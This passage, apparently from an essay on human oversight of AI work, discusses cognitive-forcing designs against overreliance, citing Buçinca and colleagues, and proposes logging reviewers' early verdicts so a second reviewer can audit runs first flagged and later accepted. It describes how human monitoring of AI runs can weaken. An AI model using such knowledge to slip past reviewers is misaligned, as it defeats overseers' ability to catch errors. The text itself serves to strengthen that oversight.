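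People may also resist the extra step. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others, so a company that tested these designs only on keen volunteers might overestimate their value.

Recording early verdicts is also useful even if it doesn't change the final ones, because otherwise nobody would know which runs a reviewer first flagged and later accepted. A company could ask a second reviewer to judge each of these runs from the log, without reading the explanation. Some of the changes would be sensible corrections of false alarms.
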